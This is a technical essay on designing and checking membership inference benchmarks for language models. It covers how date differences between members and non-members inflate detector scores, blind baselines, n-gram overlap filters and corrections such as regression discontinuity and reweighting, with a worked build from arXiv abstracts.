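At 256 words, anything between 0.37 and 0.63 is compatible with guessing, and a 5% false positive rate allows just one false alarm.

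The first WikiMIA results probably correspond to the third row. Shi and colleagues report ten detection rates for Min-K% Prob at that threshold, and each matches a whole number of members out of 139. An AUC of 0.72 is still about six standard errors above chance, so it isn't due to luck. The lead of 0.05 over the loss attack is harder to judge because both detectors scored the same texts, so the standard-error formula does not apply to the difference between their AUCs. The usual check is to resample the texts many times and recompute both AUCs each time.

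The formula also assumes that the texts are independent, an assumption that is easy to violate. A page in the 32-word set can also appear as a longer extract in the 256-word set. In the fine-tuning study by Zhang and colleagues, the WikiMIA counts equal the sum of all four rows, so the same page could appear up to four times. The study fine-tuned each model on some of the non-members and tested it on the rest, so a short extract of a page could have been in the fine-tuning data and a longer extract of the same page in the test data.

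ArXivTection has a similar problem, because its hundreds of passages come from only 25 papers on each side, and passages by the same author on the same subject tend to get similar scores. If each paper counts as one observation, the standard error is 0.08. Duarte and colleagues do score whole papers, and found an AUC of 0.726 for LLaMA-2 70B and 0.908 for Claude 2.1. But they calculated their tiny p-values (about one in a trillion for LLaMA-2) from ten rounds of resampling the same papers, which seems to count each paper about ten times, so the AUCs are more informative.

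For equal groups of a reasonable size, the standard error is close to √(1/(6n)), where n is the number of texts in each group, so a builder can calculate how many texts a given precision requires. A standard error of 0.02 requires about 420 texts per group, and halving it to 0.01 requires four times as many, about 1,670.

### Errors present from the start

Shi and colleagues describe WikiMIA's non-members as "guaranteed" to be absent from the training data. Zhang and colleagues make the same claim for the patents in PatentMIA, and *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) repeats it. The claim can be wrong for several reasons even when the cutoff date is right.

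New Wikipedia pages can reuse old text because editors split long articles, translate pages from other languages and copy background paragraphs. Choosing pages about events reduces this reuse but does not remove it, since a page about a 2023 election may explain the voting system in sentences from an older page. Pages about annual events also have formulaic openings. The first sentence about one year's Academy Awards is much like the previous year's, and it may take up nearly all of a 32-word extract.

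Organisers announce the dates and venues of events such as the Academy Awards and the Tokyo Marathon in advance. WikiMIA's page-creation rule excludes Wikipedia pages that editors started early, but the model may still have read press releases and news stories with the same names and dates. This problem doesn't arise for unexpected events such as the object over Montana in February 2023, which nobody could have described beforehand.

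Authors sometimes put a paper on a personal or conference site months before they submit it to arXiv. A thesis chapter can also become a preprint years later with its abstract nearly unchanged. In both cases the arXiv date correctly records the submission, but using it to label the abstract as a non-member can be wrong because the text was already public. The same can happen with a forum question that the user had already asked on another site.

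Later edits to old pages can make member labels wrong under Meeus and colleagues' strict definition of a member. If editors rewrote a 2014 page in 2024 and the builder downloads the current text, the model may have been trained on an earlier version of the page but not on the current wording.

Like other labelling errors, all four tend to lower a detector's score, but they won't necessarily cancel out the effect of temporal shift.

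If the training cutoff is right and the date field records when a page was created, a page dated after the cutoff was not in the training data. Some of its sentences may still have been, if they were copied from older text. This matters most for short extracts, where one copied sentence can make up most of the text.

A builder with access to a model's training data can measure how much of a candidate non-member's text appears in it. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, criticise WikiMIA, StackMIA and PatentMIA for not measuring this overlap. Their own benchmark uses OLMo 2, whose training data is public, and rejects any candidate if 20% or more of its 13-word sequences occur in that data. No candidate from arXiv passed. They drew candidates from material left out of OLMo 2's datasets, not from text published after a cutoff, so new abstracts might still pass. The result suggests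 that a paper's exclusion from one dataset is poor evidence of its absence from the others, which is a reason to select non-members by date.

### A worked build from arXiv abstracts

Suppose a developer released a model with downloadable weights on 15 June 2026. The developer says it trained the model on every abstract in a public collection downloaded from arXiv on 1 December 2025, but does not publish the rest of the training data. Someone starts building the benchmark on 1 December 2026. All the counts below are invented.

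The release date plus a four-week margin is 13 July, so the non-member window starts with the next full month. The non-members will be papers first submitted between 1 August and 31 October 2026. The members will be papers in the public collection first submitted between the same dates in 2025.

The builder sets the groups a year apart so that authors in both have had between one and four months to revise their abstracts. The builder takes the members' text from the collection as it stood on 1 December 2025 and downloads the non-members on 1 December 2026. If the builder downloaded the older abstracts again on the later date, some would include another year of revisions that the model never saw.

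The builder dates each paper by the first entry in its version history and checks the earliest and latest dates in each group by eye. This check would have exposed the sorting fault of November 2025. A paper listed under several subjects counts only under its main subject.

A standard error of 0.01 requires about 1,670 texts on each side, so the builder aims for 1,700, half from computer science and half from mathematics. The standard error within each field is 0.014. A length cut of 64 words is sensible because ArxivMIA's mathematics abstracts average only 117 tokens, and a minimum of 128 words would exclude many of them and leave an unusual sample.

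| Step | New abstracts left | Old abstracts left |
|---|---|---|
| Draw 1,250 per field at random | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Remove those under 64 words | 2,180 | 2,210 |
| Remove those found online before 1 August 2026 | 2,060 | Not applied |
| Remove those with 20% overlap or more | 1,990 | Not applied |
| Draw 850 per field at random | 1,700 | 1,700 |

To check for overlap, the builder compares each new abstract with the public collection and with any searchable web crawls from before the release. A 64-word extract contains 52 sequences of 13 words. If it includes a copied 20-word sentence, 8 of those sequences (15%) overlap, and the builder keeps the abstract. A copied 25-word sentence raises the overlap to 13 sequences (25%), which is enough for the builder to remove it.

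This filter removes the most predictable non-members but no members, so it can raise a detector's AUC even if the model has memorized nothing. The builder should report scores with and without the filter.

Both groups then need identical cleaning. If the collection joined broken lines and stripped formula markup, the new abstracts need the same treatment, because a model may assign a low probability to a stray line break, and a detector would count that as a sign of non-membership. Zhang and colleagues took this precaution with PatentMIA, cleaning the pages in much the same way as a public Chinese training set had been cleaned.

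Before running any detector, the builder reads 100 of the non-members and searches for earlier copies. If none turns up, the share of non-members with earlier copies is probably below 3%. Members can't be checked the same way without the developer's final training files, so the builder has to trust the claim that every abstract was included. If the developer dropped a tenth of them, a detector with a true AUC of 0.60 would score 0.59, a tolerable loss.

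If the detector has settings to tune, such as the k in Min-K% Prob, some texts must be set aside for tuning. Liu and colleagues reserved a fifth of theirs. Doing the same here would leave 1,360 texts on each side and give a standard error of 0.011.

Finally, the builder saves the text of each abstract with the paper's identifier, version number, submission date and download date. arXiv's bulk interface provides only the latest version of each record, so a list of identifiers would not be enough to rebuild the same benchmark a year later.

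## Testing whether the benchmark measures membership or only date

Even if every label in the arXiv benchmark is correct, a detector could get a high AUC on it without finding any trace of training, because the non-members are all newer than the members, and newer text differs from older text.

Suppose a model's training data ends in 2020 and contains neither of these invented sentences: "Organisers moved the 2014 festival to the old airfield" and "Organisers asked ChatGPT to plan the 2023 festival". In the training data, "2014" appears in many sentences about past events, so the model might give it a probability of 0.02, a log-probability of −3.9. "2023" appears mostly in forecasts and might get 0.0005, or −7.6. The name "ChatGPT" didn't exist in 2020, so its probability will be lower still. Min-K% Prob averages the log-probabilities of the least likely tokens, which are often the ones that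 show a text's age, so it will probably rank the 2014 sentence well above the 2023 one. If the benchmark labels the first a member and the second a non-member, it will score this ranking as correct even though neither sentence was in the training data.

Temporal shift isn't limited to years and new names. Research topics come and go, and websites change their templates.

### Changing only the date of the non-members

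Duan and colleagues measured the effect by keeping the model and the source of the members fixed while changing the non-members. The models were from the Pythia family, and the members were Wikipedia articles from the Pile, whose copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2020. One set of non-members came from the Pile's own test portion and so covered the same years as the members. The other came from articles created between August 2023 and January 2024. They cut every text to at most 200 words. The AUCs for the 12-billion-parameter model were:

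| Detector | Non-members from the same period | Non-members from later Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Reference attack | 0.579 | 0.796 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Loss attack | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Neighbourhood attack | 0.520 | 0.626 |
| Zlib | 0.524 | 0.607 |

The neighbourhood attack compares a text's loss with that of slightly altered copies, and zlib divides the loss by the text's compressed size. The reference attack, which rose the most, compares the target model with a second model. In the notation used for the loss attack, where a higher score suggests membership:

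$$\text{Ref}(x) = LL_{\text{target}}(x) - LL_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

The second model corrects for how predictable the text is in general. A bulletin full of stock phrases gets a high log-likelihood from both models, so it scores near zero. But this works only if a text's newness lowers both log-likelihoods equally. The training data for the reference model, StableLM, included Wikipedia from March 2023, three years later than the Pile's copy. Duan and colleagues suggest that StableLM therefore predicted the new articles better than Pythia did. If so, the score partly measured the gap between the two models' cutoffs.

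On the smallest Pythia model in the comparison, with 160 million parameters, the loss attack barely beat chance when members and non-members came from the same period (AUC 0.504). It reached 0.643 when the non-members came from later Wikipedia text. Most of the 12-billion-parameter model's 0.680 therefore probably has little to do with memorisation.

Duan and colleagues also took the thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of the later Wikipedia articles as members and applied them to non-members from the Pile's own period. Min-K% Prob wrongly flagged 24.3% of them, because its threshold had separated old text from new and these non-members were old.

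Duan and colleagues repeated the exercise with arXiv papers, again cut to at most 200 words, taking members from before July 2020 and non-members from seven later months. AUC was 0.723 with papers from August 2020 and 0.795 with papers from June 2023. Temporal shift would produce such a rise, but the August 2020 figure is harder to explain. No detector had scored above 0.555 on same-period arXiv papers, and research language cannot have changed that much in a month. One possible reason is that the members go back many years, so a typical one is much older than the cutoff. Differences in collection may also have contributed, because Duan and colleagues downloaded the later papers through a different arXiv interface from the one used for the Pile and converted them themselves, although they believe that both interfaces deliver the same papers.

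### Measuring shared wording

One way to put a number on the shift is n-gram overlap, the share of a text's n-word sequences that also occur in the training data. For a text of m words and training data D, it is

$$\text{overlap}(x) = \frac{1}{m-n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-n+1}\mathbb{1}\left[x_i \ldots x_{i+n-1} \text{ occurs in } D\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the sequence occurs and 0 if it does not. "The harbour ferry sank off Marlow Point on Tuesday morning" has ten words and therefore four sequences of seven words. If the training data contains "A trawler sank off Marlow Point on Tuesday morning" and nothing closer, only the last of the four occurs in it, so the overlap is 25%.

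Duan and colleagues give two different averages for the seven-word overlap of ordinary Wikipedia non-members, 32.5% in one part of the paper and 39.3% in another. The second may be an error, since it is also their figure for arXiv. The later Wikipedia articles averaged 13.9%, much lower than either figure.

Lower overlap with the training data can raise AUC even when the dates stay the same. When Duan and colleagues kept only same-period non-members with an overlap of 20% or less, the loss attack's AUC rose from 0.516 to 0.666 on Wikipedia and from 0.527 to 0.787 on arXiv. The remaining texts were least like the training data, so they were harder for the model to predict. The overlap filter in the worked build from arXiv abstracts carries a similar but smaller risk, because it matches 13-word sequences, which recur much less often than the seven-word sequences Duan and colleagues used.

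Overlap explains only part of the shift. On arXiv, it fell from 39.3% for same-period papers to 22.7% for papers from August 2020. It was only slightly lower, at 20.5%, for June 2023 papers, but AUC kept rising between those two dates, from 0.723 to 0.795. Duan and colleagues attribute this later rise to new topics, such as language models, and to tokens that reveal when a text was written, such as dates and references. A few such tokens barely change a text's average overlap but can greatly affect its Min-K% Prob score.

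### Guessing membership without the model

Duan and colleagues could not obtain WikiMIA's exact texts, so they left open whether temporal shift accounted for its results. In mid-2024, two groups largely answered that question by measuring how well a classifier could predict the labels from the text alone, without querying the model. Such a classifier is called a blind baseline, and it should do no better than chance on a fair benchmark.

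Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried three kinds:

- Date matching extracts every date in a text and predicts "member" if the latest one falls before a chosen point.
- A bag-of-words classifier learns from labelled examples which words are typical of each group, ignoring their order. They trained it on 80% of the texts and tested it on the remaining 20%, averaging over ten folds.
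- A rare-word rule looks for sequences of one to five words that are much commoner among members than among non-members. It then labels any held-out text containing one of them a member.

On WikiMIA, date matching alone identified 52.3% of members at a 5% false positive rate. The best published detector, a refinement of Min-K% Prob with full access to the model's token probabilities, identified 43.2%. The bag-of-words classifier identified 94.7%.

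Seven other datasets gave the same ranking by very different margins:

| Members and non-members | Measure | Best detector | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (old and new books) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Pile Wikipedia and later Wikipedia | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Pile arXiv and August 2020 papers | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| All earlier arXiv and March 2023 papers | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
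| February 2023 and March 2023 papers | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg books | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

The last two rows show that differences other than date can also separate members from non-members. In LAION-MI, the non-members' captions had been translated into English and the two groups matched on average, but unusual captions still distinguished them.

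The comparison slightly favours the bag-of-words and rare-word classifiers, because they learned from labelled texts in the same dataset, while most detectors use no labelled texts. When a blind classifier wins, it shows that the texts alone differ enough to account for the detector's score, but it doesn't prove that the detector relies on the same clues. Das and colleagues conclude that such evaluations provide no evidence about what a model has memorised. That seems right for WikiMIA. The blind classifier's lead of 2.7% to 2.5% on the papers from neighbouring months is much weaker evidence, though the detector's result there is so close to the 1% expected by chance that there is little to explain.

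Meeus and colleagues released similar work in the same week. They used a random forest, which takes a vote among many small decision trees, here 500 trees of at most two levels each. Its inputs were the counts of words that appear in at least 5% of the training texts. They also listed the words that contributed most:

| Benchmark | Blind AUC | Some of the most telling words |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA, shortest extracts | 0.99 | 2014, 2022, 2023 |
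| Full arXiv papers | 0.69 | 2007, 2010, prove |
| StackMIA | 0.61 | magnetic, people, surface |
| ArxivMIA | 0.60 | training, github, mathbb |

ArxivMIA does much better than WikiMIA because abstracts contain few dates. A Wikipedia page about an event nearly always says when it happened, and the newest citation in a full paper shows roughly when it was written. An abstract seldom mentions a year or cites anything. Its subject can still hint at its date, since recent abstracts are more likely to mention training a model or posting code on GitHub.

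That remaining difference still matters, because the random forest scores 0.596 without using a language model, almost matching the 0.603 of Liu and colleagues' detector, the best on ArxivMIA. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) points to other evidence against a large membership signal in that detector's score. It cites the detector's results on models whose developers had deliberately planted questions from standard tests in the training data. The planted and withheld questions came from the same tests and did not differ by date, and the detector scored 0.540 on questions planted once and 0.519 on questions planted twice.

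### Scores when the dates match

If date clues produced most of the published performance, scores should drop sharply when members and non-members come from the same period. On ordinary text, they mostly do. Chen, Han and Miyao (2025), in *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack*, ran up to 5,760 experiments per detector on Pythia and OLMo models, varying the subject, text length and model size. Members and non-members came from different portions of the same datasets, and most AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.52.

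Even the detector that most often scored above 0.55 did so in fewer than a tenth of the experiments. Some of these scores must be due to luck, because with 100 texts on each side, the minimum in the Pythia experiments, a detector guessing at random would score above 0.55 about one time in nine. A few scores, up to 0.923, were far too high to be luck. One good score on a matched set is therefore weak evidence that a detector works in general.

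OLMo-Detect, the benchmark built on OLMo 2's public training data, shows that some membership signal remains after members and non-members are matched. Shi and colleagues matched the two groups on vocabulary, length and, where possible, date and quality. Their bag-of-words classifier scored within 0.02 of 0.5 on every type of text, but the best detectors still averaged 0.68. Much of the signal came from collections of purpose-written mathematics problems, where the more effective detectors averaged 0.86, compared with 0.59 on everything else.

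They then undid the matching by keeping the non-members and redrawing the members at random from the same sources, controlling only for length. On mathematical web pages, the loss attack's AUC rose by 0.29 and zlib's fell by 0.31. The largest change for any detector was 0.42. The mismatch covered quality and vocabulary as well as date, so these numbers don't measure temporal shift alone. The results do show that a shift doesn't always inflate scores, as the loss attack's below-chance result on ArxivMIA had already suggested. A low score on a mismatched benchmark therefore doesn't show that a detector fails, and a ranking of detectors on such a benchmark may only reflect how each one responds to the mismatch.

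### Checking a new benchmark

The example benchmark built from arXiv abstracts contains 1,700 members from August to October 2025 and 1,700 non-members from the same months of 2026. Its builder can check the benchmark in three ways before testing any detector on the target model.

The test that takes the least work is a blind baseline. The builder divides the abstracts into ten folds, trains a bag-of-words classifier on nine, scores the tenth, and repeats until every abstract has a score from a classifier that wasn't trained on it. Papers by the same authors should go in the same fold, or the classifier may learn to recognise a research group. On BookMIA, the blind AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.803 when Das and colleagues kept each author's books on one side of the train-test split. With 1,700 texts in each class, the standard error at chance is about 0.01, so an AUC above 0.52 suggests a real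 difference between the classes.

The builder should then look at the words that best distinguish members from non-members. A word like "2026" suggests that the two sets differ by date, while a stray formatting code suggests a cleaning mistake, which is easy to fix.

AUC alone is not enough to judge a blind baseline either. In the comparison of all earlier arXiv papers with those from March 2023, Das and colleagues guessed "member" for any paper whose citations all predated 2022. This identified 10.6% of members with no false positives, because very old papers are easy to recognise even when recent ones are not. The builder should report the blind baseline's TPR at 5% FPR alongside the detector's.

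A blind baseline can score near 0.5 even when the groups differ, because the classifier may miss the difference or have too few examples to learn it. Meeus and colleagues got 0.534 when they compared papers from February and March 2023, the months either side of a cutoff, but their classifier ignored any word found in fewer than 5% of papers. Das and colleagues looked for rare words in the same two months and found that "GPT-4" and "iccvfinalcopy" were about 25 times as common in March as in February. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, and "iccvfinalcopy" is a formatting tag for a conference with a deadline on 8 March.

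A stronger classifier narrows this gap. The builder could fine-tune a small language model on the labelled abstracts, as long as the model's original training data predates both groups. Otherwise the model may have memorised some of the members, and the baseline would no longer be blind.

The second check is n-gram overlap with the training data. Duan and colleagues recommend comparing the overlap of the candidate non-members with that of texts the developer held out from the same source. If the candidates' overlap is clearly lower, they are probably unrepresentative. The worked build has no held-out texts because the developer used every abstract in the collection. The builder can instead measure how much both groups overlap with older abstracts, from before August 2025. If the 2025 group shares 12% of its seven-word sequences with those abstracts and the 2026 group shares 11%, the wording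 has not changed much. This check can miss new topics and telltale tokens, as the arXiv papers from 2020 to 2023 showed.

For the third check, the builder runs the detector on a control model trained before either group was written. Llama 3.1 70B would work, since its stated cutoff is December 2023 and its weights have been public since July 2024. Neither group was in the control's training data, so if the detector still separates them, it is responding to differences in the texts. A score of 0.58 on the target model is almost no evidence of memorisation if the detector scores 0.57 on the control, but membership becomes a much better explanation if the control score is 0.50. This check is more direct than a blind baseline because it uses the same detector and so picks up whatever that detector responds to.

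The control model must predate the member texts. Braun uses token probabilities from an independent model in a similar way, and warns that the correction will be too large if this model has trained on the suspect texts. The builder would then attribute to the texts themselves a difference caused by memorisation, though this error at least makes the test too cautious.

An old control can also mislead in the other direction, by missing a temporal shift that affects the target. Llama 3.1's training data predates both a method named in spring 2025 and one named in summer 2026, while the target's training data includes many papers about the first and none about the second. Temporal shift can therefore separate members from non-members on the target but not on the control. The ideal control would share the target's cutoff but have trained without these particular members, and such a model rarely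 exists. The control should at least be similar in size to the target, because larger models separated old Wikipedia from new more sharply in Duan and colleagues' experiment.

Braun adds a test of the software. The builder randomly splits the non-members in half, labels one half as members, and runs the whole procedure several times. The AUCs should scatter around 0.5, and if they don't, the code has a fault.

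### When recognising new text is a legitimate task

A detector's reliance on date arguably doesn't matter if it gives the right answer. Duan and colleagues concede that telling members from later text is a realistic task with practical uses, though it differs from ordinary membership inference.

The reply holds when the texts have no known date and age predicts membership among them as it does in the benchmark. For example, someone sorting undated web pages into those a model could have trained on and those it could not can use a page's apparent age as evidence. But that person should use the best tool available, which on WikiMIA is a word-count classifier. It is more accurate than the detectors and needs no access to the model. A detector is worth adding only if the two together do better than the classifier alone.

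In most disputes, the text's date is already known. A newspaper that suspects a developer of copying a 2019 article knows when it published the article and wants to know whether the developer used it. A detector that only recognises old text would flag every article the newspaper might ask about, because all of them are old. The same problem applies to test writers who want to know whether their questions leaked before the cutoff.

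Some papers require a detector to beat the blind baseline instead of 0.5. Meeus and colleagues see two problems with this. On a benchmark like WikiMIA, the baseline is almost perfect, so no detector could beat it, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the model memorised nothing. A simple baseline also misses some of the differences between the groups, so a detector could beat it by picking up subtler signs of age.

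### Discarding a result or correcting it

Braun's protocol first tests whether the two groups of texts are exchangeable, meaning that if the model had trained on neither, nothing in the texts would help an analyst tell which group each came from. The test uses a classifier that combines word and character patterns, simple measures such as length, and token probabilities from an independent model. If the groups fail, the protocol gives no verdict, however large the detector's score.

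Braun applied the test to two Pythia models. On two types of text from the Pile, with members and non-members from the Pile's own portions, the blind classifier's accuracy was between 0.490 and 0.521, and the detector found no sign of memorisation. On WikiMIA, the blind accuracy was about 0.86. The detector's result there was statistically significant for both models, but Braun rejected it. Pythia probably did train on many of WikiMIA's members, so the detector may have found real memorisation, but the data cannot separate that from the effect of date. Passing the test does not prove that a benchmark measures membership, because, as Braun acknowledges, the test covers only the features that the analyst thought to include.

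Other work from 2026 tries to correct the score. Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, treat a time split like a medical study in which patients chose their own treatment. The treatment is inclusion in the training data, and the outcome is the detector's score. They define memorisation as the average effect of inclusion,

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0)]$$

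where Y(1) is a text's score if the model trained on it and Y(0) is its score if the model did not. Only one of the two exists for any text, so the analyst has to compare similar texts from the two groups. For this to work, membership must be as good as random among texts with the same features. Every text must also have had some chance of being in either group, a condition statisticians call overlap (no relation to n-gram overlap).

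A time split makes these conditions hard to satisfy together. If the analyst describes each text in great detail, the description reveals the date, which determines membership, so no comparable texts remain on the other side of the cutoff. A coarse description may leave out differences that affect the detector.

*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) takes a similar approach with propensity scores. A text's propensity score π is the estimated probability that a text with its features is a member, which is what a blind classifier produces. A standard way to use these scores is to weight each non-member by π/(1 − π), so that the non-members as a whole resemble the members. A new abstract that could pass for an old one, with π = 0.5, gets a weight of 1, while an obviously new one, with π = 0.01, gets a weight of about 0.01.

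How well this correction works depends on how many non-members resemble members. With a blind AUC of 0.60, as on ArxivMIA, many should, so the correction is worth trying. On WikiMIA, where the blind AUC is 0.99, almost every non-member would count for very little. A few pages from 2023 that happen to read like older ones would determine the result, so it is better to follow Braun and discard that benchmark.

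## Reducing the date difference between members and non-members

Reweighting works on texts already collected, but a benchmark builder who is still choosing texts can make members and non-members more alike from the start. The least disruptive way is to take both groups from close to the cutoff, which still lets dates serve as membership labels. If the date gap has to stay wide, the builder can edit or select texts until the groups look alike. For models with public training data, the builder can look up membership directly instead of using dates.

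### Sampling close to the cutoff

Meeus and colleagues proposed applying regression discontinuity design to language models by comparing text from just before the training cutoff with text from just after it. Economists use this method to study, for example, a welfare programme that admits households with incomes below a fixed limit. Households in the programme are poorer than those outside it, so comparing the two groups reveals little about the programme's effect. Economists instead compare households just under the limit with those just over it, because these are much alike.

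If s is a detector's score and c is the cutoff, the quantity of interest is the jump in the average score at c:

$$\tau = \lim_{t \uparrow c}\mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{date}=t] - \lim_{t \downarrow c}\mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{date}=t]$$

The idea is that temporal shift makes scores drift gradually, while membership ends abruptly. The standard estimate, as *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) explains, comes from fitting a separate curve to each side and measuring the gap between the two at the cutoff. Take these invented monthly averages for a model whose training data ends in February:

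| Nov | Dec | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.50 | −2.51 | −2.52 | −2.53 | −2.58 | −2.59 | −2.60 | −2.61 |

Scores average −2.515 in the four months before the cutoff and −2.595 in the four months after it, a difference of 0.08. Half of that difference is drift, because scores fall by 0.01 a month on both sides of the cutoff. Extending the two trend lines to the cutoff at the end of February gives −2.535 and −2.575, a jump of 0.04. Comparing only February with March gives 0.05, which is close to the fitted estimate and doesn't require fitting any lines.

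Meeus and colleagues took this simpler route with OpenLLaMA, whose public training data includes arXiv papers up to February 2023. They started with 13,155 papers from February and 16,213 from March, kept those with at least 5,000 words, and split the first 5,000 words of each into 25 passages. The blind AUC was 0.534, compared with 0.69 on an earlier set whose members came from the whole history of arXiv.

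Detectors did no better than the blind classifier. On single passages, seven of them had AUCs between 0.497 and 0.516. A reference attack had the highest AUC, but it is well within what chance could produce. With about 1,000 papers on each side, counting each paper once gives a standard error of 0.013. The reported error of 0.003, which would imply a real but tiny effect, treats passages from the same paper as independent.

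The narrow date window probably did not cause the low scores. The same seven detectors scored only 0.514 to 0.537 on a Pythia model when tested with arXiv passages from the Pile's training and test sets.

A month is still long enough for vocabulary to change. Das and colleagues picked out words that were much more common in the February papers, such as "pre-registered" and "speaker-dependent". Using only these words, their blind rule identified 2.7% of members at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 2.5% for the best detector. The remaining difference in wording is therefore about as large as the signal the benchmark is supposed to measure.

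Fitting curves won't remove sudden changes, such as those caused by the arrival of GPT-4 or a conference deadline. The worked arXiv example mostly avoids the effect of annual deadlines because its groups are a year apart.

The cutoff excludes all later text from the training data, not just the later papers in the benchmark. A February paper on a new method is easier to predict if the model was trained on ten other February papers about it, even if it wasn't trained on that one. The jump at the cutoff therefore includes the effect of training on the month's other papers, and part of it would remain for a February paper that the developer had left out.

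### The cost of a narrow window

Membership labels are least certain near the cutoff, because crawls cover the last few months before it thinly and late data collection can bring in text from the months after. Meeus and colleagues avoided this problem because OpenLLaMA's training data is public. Suppose the training data were not public, and 40% of the supposed members were missing from it while 20% of the supposed non-members were included. A detector with a true AUC of 0.60 would then score 0.54. Thin coverage also makes membership decline gradually instead of ending abruptly, and anyone fitting a line to the results would partly mistake this decline for drift.

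The source must also publish many texts. arXiv adds more than 10,000 papers a month, which is more than enough for the 1,670 texts per group needed for a standard error of 0.01. With a source of 100 suitable texts a month, using one month on each side of the cutoff would give a standard error of 0.041. Halving that error would take four months on each side, which would put the groups four months apart on average. Meeus and colleagues point out that a benchmark builder interested in crime novels would struggle to find enough texts.

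*Nob-MIAs* (Eichler, Champeil et al., 2024) calls the approach impractical because it needs many known documents around a date that developers often state wrongly. This objection is too pessimistic for arXiv and an open model, but fair for most commercial models. In the worked build, the public collection ends on 1 December 2025 and the safe date is 13 July 2026, so the narrowest possible gap is more than seven months. Moving members and non-members that close together would shorten the original gap by a few months but put them in different seasons, so it is probably not worth doing.

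Even a clean result applies only to recent text. A paper posted a month before the cutoff has had little time to spread to other websites, so the training data probably contains few copies of it. A detector that fails on such papers might still work on a well-known article that appears a hundred times in the training data.

### Removing dates and matching words

The most obvious edit is to delete years and other dates. This would help most with WikiMIA, where years are the words that best distinguish members from non-members. It is not enough in general, because a blind classifier still scores 0.60 on ArxivMIA's abstracts, which contain hardly any dates. Deletion also leaves damaged sentences, and the effect of that damage on a model's output is unrelated to membership.

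Other clues can remain after dates are matched, as with books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright works. Many training sets include a 2019 copy of the library, so researchers use later additions as non-members. Meeus's group restricted both sets to books first published between 1850 and 1910, which should have removed any difference in period. A blind classifier still separated them almost perfectly, because the library had changed the standard text at the start and end of its files.

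Cutting the first and last tenth of every book lowered the blind AUC only to 0.889. The words that distinguished members from non-members now included "mediæval" and "colored", because the later additions contained fewer old spellings and offensive terms. Das and colleagues, using a different method, also found differences in the text itself. When they ignored formatting, their blind rule still identified 16.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate.

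Eichler and colleagues tried to repair this dataset by selection. They started with 7,300 members and 2,400 non-members from the same publication period, with the library's own text already removed. A blind classifier scored 0.84 on random samples of them.

Their first algorithm matches n-gram overlap. It sets aside a random sample of members and measures how much each one overlaps with the remaining members. It then adds non-members one at a time, always choosing the book that brings the two distributions of overlap closest together. The measure of closeness is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance,

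$$D = \max_v \left| F_{\text{members}}(v) - F_{\text{non-members}}(v) \right|$$

where F(v) is the share of books with an overlap of at most v. The distance fell from 0.222 to 0.034, but the blind AUC only fell from 0.84 to 0.82.

Eichler and colleagues conclude that similar overlap is not enough to make a benchmark fair. The conclusion is sound, but their test was weak because they counted sequences of seven characters rather than seven words, and most of those recur in any large collection of English books. Only five of the selected non-members had an overlap below 80%, so the overlap scores did little to distinguish one book from another.

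The second algorithm uses the blind classifier itself:

1. Train a blind classifier on a random sample of members and non-members.
2. Use it to score the remaining books, where 0 means a confident "non-member" and 1 a confident "member".
3. Keep the books from each group with scores closest to 0.5.

A new classifier trained on the selected books scored 0.58, and TPR at 5% FPR fell from 30% to 13%. The best detector, which combines 52 membership scores, fell from 0.740 to 0.634 on OpenLLaMA-3B but only from 0.692 to 0.670 on Pythia-2.8B. Because a classifier can reach 0.58 from the texts alone, at most a small part of either of the detector's lower scores can count as evidence of memorisation.

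The selected books may differ in some new way that affects Pythia's scores. After the selection, Min-K% Prob rose from 0.544 to 0.665 on Pythia but barely changed on OpenLLaMA (0.523 to 0.520), although both models had trained on the 2019 books. Removing a bias should not normally improve a detector's score on one model and leave it near chance on another.

The selection algorithm keeps at most a quarter of the texts in each group. In the worked build, 1,990 new abstracts pass the earlier filters, so it would keep at most 497 per group, and the standard error would rise from 0.010 to 0.018. The remaining abstracts would also be unusual, such as those of new papers on old topics.

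A low blind AUC also does not rule out clues in a few texts. The builders of LAION-MI also used a classifier to select captions, but Das and colleagues found a special space character in 0.3% of the members' captions and in practically none of the non-members', because the translation software could not produce it. The builder should therefore check the result with a different kind of classifier from the one that selected the texts.

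### How a filter can create a new difference

Filtering for n-gram overlap is meant to remove non-members whose text is already largely in the training data, rather than to reduce the date difference. Duan and colleagues built their benchmark, MIMIR, from the Pile's own training and test portions, so members and non-members cover the same dates. The milder of its two versions removes a non-member if more than 80% of its 13-word sequences occur in the training data, and the stricter one if more than 20% of its 7-word sequences do.

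Meeus and colleagues ran their blind classifier on both versions and on unfiltered samples from the Pile. The last two columns give Duan and colleagues' results for the loss attack on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model:

| Source | Blind, unfiltered | Blind, mild | Blind, strict | Loss attack, mild | Loss attack, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.497 | 0.516 | 0.580 | 0.516 | 0.666 |
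| arXiv | 0.502 | 0.501 | 0.730 | 0.527 | 0.787 |
| PubMed Central | 0.481 | 0.508 | 0.783 | 0.506 | 0.780 |
| GitHub | 0.507 | 0.679 | 0.860 | 0.678 | 0.878 |

When members and non-members are split at random, a blind classifier, which never queries the model, finds no difference between them. The strict filter introduces a detectable difference, and on GitHub even the mild filter does, because code is so repetitive that only unusual files pass it. On PubMed Central and GitHub, the loss attack scores about the same as the blind classifier.

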